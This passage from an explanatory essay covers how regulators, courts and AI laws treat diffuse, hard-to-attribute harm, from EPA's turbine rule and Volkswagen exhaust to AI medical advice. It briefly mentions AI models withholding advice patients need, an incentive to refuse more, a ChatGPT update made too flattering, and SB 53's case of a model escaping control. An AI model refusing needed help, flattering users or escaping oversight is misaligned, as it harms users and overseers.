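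The complaint about averages has some merit. Oldenkamp's team used a fixed number of deaths per kilotonne for Volkswagens in Europe and got about twice the rate that Chossière's team found by modeling where the exhaust went. But EPA could have addressed this by modeling each location or publishing a wider range.

In reply, *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, from the research organization Resources for the Future, points out that EPA had reported ranges for decades and had tested how its results changed with other response functions. It also objects that EPA still published costs in dollars, even though they are uncertain too, since companies often find cheaper ways to comply than regulators expect. EPA's cost range for the turbine rule reflects only different guesses about how many turbines of one type companies will build.

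EPA also questioned whether it should count benefits in places that already meet the national air standards. Resources for the Future answers that a standard is a policy choice and that pollution below it can still be harmful. The Medicare study described earlier supports this, since deaths rose more steeply with fine particles at concentrations below 12 µg/m³, the national limit at the time.

Critics mainly object that a benefit with no dollar value counts as zero when it is compared with costs. In NRDC's *Lawsuit Challenges New EPA Air Pollution Standards that Discount Human Life*, a lawyer for the environmental group accuses EPA of trying to erase the human cost of pollution "with zeros on a spreadsheet". EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, wrote that the agency would still consider lives saved, and a spokesperson told ABC News (2026) that not monetizing an effect "DOES NOT equal not considering"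 it. The turbine analysis describes the illnesses that the pollutants cause and gives the change in emissions, but it doesn't estimate the number of deaths or hospital visits, or their dollar value.

The missing number was probably small for this rule. EPA expected the rule to save industry between $34 million and $87 million overall, because it relaxed the limit for one type of efficient turbine while tightening others. The agency's yearly figures for 2027 to 2032 add up to a range from a 765-ton cut in nitrogen oxides to a 220-ton increase. At the 1.6 deaths per kilotonne that Barrett's team found for American Volkswagens, that range runs from about one death prevented to a third of a death caused. This estimate is rough, because the turbines will run for decades after 2032 and the death rate comes from car emissions.

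The omission matters more for comparing the rule with a stricter one. E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule* reports that EPA's 2024 proposal came with an estimate of up to $670 million in long-term health benefits. The final rule has no similar figure, so the analysis doesn't show how much health the agency gave up in return for the savings.

The effect on other rules may be limited. In *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution’s Health Impacts Dropped from EPA Assessments* (Samantaroy, 2026), Michael Brauer, who studies the health effects of air pollution, says he is not yet convinced the change will make a big difference. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to set national air standards by their effect on health, whatever the cost. Brauer does expect more lawsuits, in which judges may ask for benefits that the agency has not calculated. In WBHM's *The EPA is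 changing how it considers the costs and benefits*, Jeff Holmstead, a lawyer and former head of EPA's air office, says some rules on hazardous pollutants already assess health without a dollar value, but he adds that a sophisticated cost-benefit analysis has to try to value both costs and benefits.

Six health and environmental groups challenged the turbine rule in court in March, and so did the oil and gas industry (Bloomberg Law, *Environmental Groups, Fossil Fuel Sector Challenge EPA Air Rule*, 2026). EPA has meanwhile extended the practice to its analysis for a repeal of limits on toxic pollution from power plants, which also neither quantified the health effects of particles nor gave them a dollar value (Inside Climate News, *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards*). In June, a federal appeals court refused to let EPA abandon its 2024 standard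 for fine particles, though that case was not about how the agency values health (Daly, *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot*, 2026). In early December, EPA rejected requests to reconsider its decision on the turbine rule's health benefits (Headwaters Wire, *EPA denies one petition, partially denies another on turbine emission standards*, 2026). The rule remains in force.

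Outside researchers have estimated some of the missing numbers. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that final and proposed rollbacks of vehicle and power plant standards will cause 95,000 early deaths between 2032 and 2050. For the power plant repeal alone, it values the lost health benefits at more than twice the savings that EPA claimed. Resources for the Future has criticized EPA's new policy, and its estimate depends on guesses about cars and electricity demand decades ahead. But if the estimate is even roughly right, the power plant repeal is a net loss that appears to be a net saving only because health effects were left out.

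### Why courts ask a different question

A regulator can act on an estimate of total harm without knowing which people were harmed, but someone who sues over an injury usually has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused that particular injury. A population total can therefore be well supported without helping any of the people it counts prove their own case.

Some courts have used the attributable fraction to turn "more likely than not" into a number:

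(RR − 1) ÷ RR is above 50% only if RR is above 2

If an exposure doubles the rate of a disease, half of the cases among exposed people are extra. Without other information, each patient then seems to have an even chance of being one of those extra cases. A US federal appeals court applied this reasoning in 1995 in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a case about whether a morning sickness drug had caused birth defects, and the Texas Supreme Court took a similar view in a 1997 case about the same drug. In a 1992 case about asbestos and colon cancer, New Jersey's highest court had declined to treat a doubled risk as a fixed requirement.

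No one harmed by Volkswagen's exhaust could meet this test. Suppose the cars added 0.08 µg/m³ of fine particles to the air that one person breathed, about seven times the average for Europeans over 30. With the response function from the German study, that gives

RR = exp(0.0104 × 0.08) ≈ 1.0008

If this person died of heart disease, the attributable fraction would be about 0.08%. The cars would have had to add about 67 µg/m³ to double the risk. The British lawsuits against carmakers avoid this difficulty because the claimants are suing as car owners, not as people who breathed the exhaust.

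Applied strictly, the rule is also a poor way to make companies pay for the harm they do. Suppose 1,000 exposed people have a disease. If the RR is 1.9, about 474 of the cases are extra, but every claimant loses. If it is 2.1, about 524 are extra, and every claimant could win. A small change in the RR, well within the uncertainty of most studies, can take the company from owing nothing to compensating all 1,000 people.

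The epidemiologist Sander Greenland made a more basic objection in *Relation of Probability of Causation to Relative Risk and Doubling Dose* (1999). The attributable fraction leaves out hastened cases, so it does not equal the probability that the exposure contributed to a given case. The soldiers with leukemia in the earlier example had an RR of 1.33, so a court that required an RR of 2 would rule against all of them, even if the radiation had hastened every case. Greenland concluded that calculating the probability of causation from relative risks requires assumptions about how the exposure produces the disease.

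The objection is correct, and it means that an RR below 2 does not prove that the exposure probably had no part in an illness. But claimants have the burden of proof, so they must still show that the probability is above 50%, which they cannot do if it is unknown. The loss from a hastened death can also be very small. If the harm from the German Volkswagens was spread evenly, each European over 30 lost 20 minutes of life, worth about €5 at the German study's value of a life-year, and would have no reason to sue despite having been harmed.

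Britain's compensation scheme for nuclear workers with cancer partly avoids the all-or-nothing result by paying part of the full amount when the calculated probability of causation is between 20% and 50%. The calculation still depends on relative risks, so Greenland's objection applies here too. For an exposure like Volkswagen's, the probability would be far below 20%.

People harmed by bad AI advice may have better evidence, since a stored conversation can show exactly what the assistant told them, though not what would have happened otherwise. In the invented estimate of injuries from bad advice, wrongly waiting added one percentage point to the risk of serious injury. If 4% of the people who waited would have been seriously injured even with prompt care, waiting raised the risk to 5%. The RR is then 5 ÷ 4, or 1.25, and the attributable fraction is 20%. Even with a complete transcript,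 an injured user would need medical evidence about their own case to show a more than 50% probability that the advice caused the injury.

### AI laws that count incidents

Two AI laws define the harm that concerns them in terms of incidents. Under the EU's AI Act, a serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
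- serious harm to property or the environment
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights

Under the EU AI Act, a single death is enough to count as a serious incident. Providers of high-risk systems, which include software for credit scoring, hiring and emergency triage, must report a serious incident once they establish a causal link to their system or a reasonable likelihood of one. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have also had to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce this duty in August 2026. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk rules too, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, in most cases until as late as December 2027.

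California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a much higher threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also have either given expert-level help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon, committed a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

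Harm spread over millions of small events could never meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, however large the total. The invented assistant causes 480 extra serious injuries, almost ten times the law's threshold of 50, but in 480 separate consultations. Giving poor medical advice is also not one of the three kinds of conduct the law lists.

Any one of those 480 injuries could be a serious incident under the EU Act, if the law's reporting duties covered the assistant. But the developer would have to learn of the injury and then judge that a causal link was reasonably likely. The Act sets no numerical threshold for "reasonable likelihood", and a developer could argue that 20% is too low. For a harm like Volkswagen's, the probability of a causal link in any individual case would be 0.08%, which is far too low to qualify.

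The clause on fundamental rights fits diffuse harm better, because statistics can be evidence of discrimination even when no single refusal can be proved unfair. If the hypothetical credit score disadvantaged an ethnic minority, the gap of two wrongful refusals per 100 good borrowers might breach equality law without causing any diagnosable injury. The EU Act may therefore cover biased decisions more easily than degraded advice, though a court would have to decide whether a gap of that size broke the law.

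### Measuring AI thresholds by expected harm

Companies that build advanced AI publish thresholds of their own, levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. The wording differs so much that outsiders can hardly compare them. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, published in July, propose translating thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons into a common unit, the harm that a model would be expected to add each year:

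Added harm = (attempts × success rate × harm per success) with AI − the same product without AI

Suppose criminals attempt a type of fraud one million times a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $5,000. The yearly harm is $50 million. If AI raises the number of attempts to 1.2 million and the success rate to 1.5%, the yearly harm rises to $90 million, an increase of $40 million.

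Anterola and colleagues calculate that unrestricted public access to a model with the hacking ability of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add about $68 billion a year in harm from cybercrime. About 73% of that comes from phishing, email fraud and ordinary malware, which is diffuse harm in the sense used here. They note that most of these events fall far below SB 53's threshold of $1 billion for a single incident, though their combined harm is many times that amount. A limit on expected yearly harm would therefore cover losses that a limit on single incidents leaves out.

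The team acknowledges that its inputs are weak. It chose most of them by its own judgment, and the starting figure of $500 billion for all cybercrime could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It also assumed that AI gives defenders no help. If better defenses cancelled three quarters of the added harm from the most common crimes, the total would fall to about $31 billion. The team's only strong claim about the amounts is therefore that public access to such a model would add more than $1 billion a year in harm, which holds across the whole range for the starting figure.

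Even for cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues propose a trigger based on whether a model can ever complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. They would keep this trigger if the dollar figures changed, so they use the harm estimate to explain why the ability matters, not to set the threshold. They found too little evidence to calculate a figure for biological weapons. For AI that automates AI research, they suggest watching for a jump in the rate of progress instead.

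The proposal covers only people who misuse AI, but its formula has the same form as the one used earlier for bad medical advice. A regulator could keep SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries but apply it per year instead of per incident. The hypothetical assistant, with 480 extra injuries and a simulated range of 90 to 810, would exceed that threshold even at the low end. The difficulty would be replacing the invented inputs with measured ones.

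### Which decision needs which estimate

A figure can be far too uncertain for one purpose and good enough for another:

| Decision | What the decision-maker needs to know |
|---|---|
| Order an investigation | A credible sign of an excess that could be large |
| Require access to data | Which missing inputs the data would supply, and whether they could change a decision |
| Recall or repair a model | Whether the benefit exceeds the cost, compared with the version that would replace it |
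| Set a fine according to harm | A total for the excess, under an agreed definition of misbehavior |
| Compensate individuals | Who lost something, and how much |

Investigators need the least evidence. The West Virginia engineers tested three cars, far too few to estimate deaths, but two had large, unexplained gaps between their road and laboratory emissions, which gave regulators ample reason to ask questions. Similarly, a sharp rise in one fault after a model update could justify an inquiry.

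A very wide range can itself be a reason to demand data. In the invented estimate of injuries, a developer's logs could largely settle two of the four uncertain inputs: the share of consultations that are urgent and the rate of excess errors. The highest estimate would then be nine times the lowest instead of 81 times. Logs alone could not settle the other two, the share of people who follow the advice and the added risk from delay, so a regulator would need to link the logs to health records or pay for separate studies.

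A regulator deciding on a recall only needs to know whether the harm it would prevent is worth more than the recall costs. Germany's order to repair the Volkswagens looked worthwhile even at the lowest estimate of deaths. Suppose that fixing the assistant would cost €5 million and that society values avoiding a serious injury at €100,000. The fix would be worth €48 million if it prevented 480 injuries and €9 million if it prevented 90, so the developer should make it in either case. It would cost more than it saved only if all four inputs were at their lowest, which gives 30 injuries.

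Withdrawing the assistant altogether could prevent injuries or cause them, depending on what users would do instead. Going back to a previous version is usually a simpler decision. In April 2025, OpenAI took only days to withdraw an update that made ChatGPT too flattering, although nobody had estimated the harm, and it lost little by doing so.

Setting a fine that matches the harm requires much more. A fine for each wrong decision by the invented assistant discussed earlier would vary fivefold depending on which of the three definitions of misbehavior was used, even if everyone agreed on the data. Lawmakers can avoid this problem by setting a maximum fine instead, as SB 53 does at $1 million per violation. That limit is easy to apply but could be trivial compared with the harm.

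Compensation is the most demanding use of a harm estimate because it requires identifying who was harmed. American hospitals could restore kidney patients' lost waiting time because they could recalculate each patient's old test results. Nothing similar is possible for people who breathed diesel exhaust, so US authorities used a remedy that did not require finding them. Volkswagen had to pay about $2.9 billion into a trust for projects that cut nitrogen oxides, such as replacing old buses and trucks. An AI developer could likewise pay for free nurse hotlines or independent testing. That would offset some of the harm, but most of the people who benefited would not be the ones who had been hurt.

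### Acting on rough numbers

One reason to act on a rough estimate is that a regulator who leaves a harm out of a comparison treats it as zero, which may be less plausible than any figure in the estimated range. Waiting also allows more exposure, a particular problem when harm is delayed, because most of the exposure will have happened by the time a long study is finished.

However, multiplying guesses can make them look like measurements, as in the downward trend Mengesha's team calculated for bad chatbot replies. People with a stake in the answer can also choose inputs that suit them, and central estimates tend to be repeated without their ranges. Three members of the British pollution committee objected to publishing death counts for nitrogen dioxide partly for that reason.

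Regulation can also cause harm. If regulators penalize wrong medical answers but not unhelpful ones, developers have a reason to make their models refuse more questions. Gringras's experiment suggests that some models already withhold advice that patients need. A rule based on error counts could therefore increase injuries while reducing errors.

These objections are strongest when it is unclear whether an action would help or harm, as with withdrawing an AI medical assistant. They are much weaker when only the size of the effect is uncertain and the remedy costs little, as with repairing a known fault. EPA's argument for dropping its health values rests on uncertainty about size. Its own scientists do not doubt that fine particles shorten lives, and even a wide range would have been more informative than no estimate.

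AI regulators face a further problem because the companies they regulate hold much of the missing evidence. If regulators always resolve uncertainty in a developer's favor, the developer gains by keeping its logs private. A regulator could reverse that incentive by assuming a high error rate until the developer supplies data that support a lower one. This would be hard on small companies that cannot afford the measurements, and it would work only for inputs that can be estimated from logs. Logs don't show, for example, how much risk a day's delay in treating an asthma attack adds, and it would be unfair to make a developer prove it.
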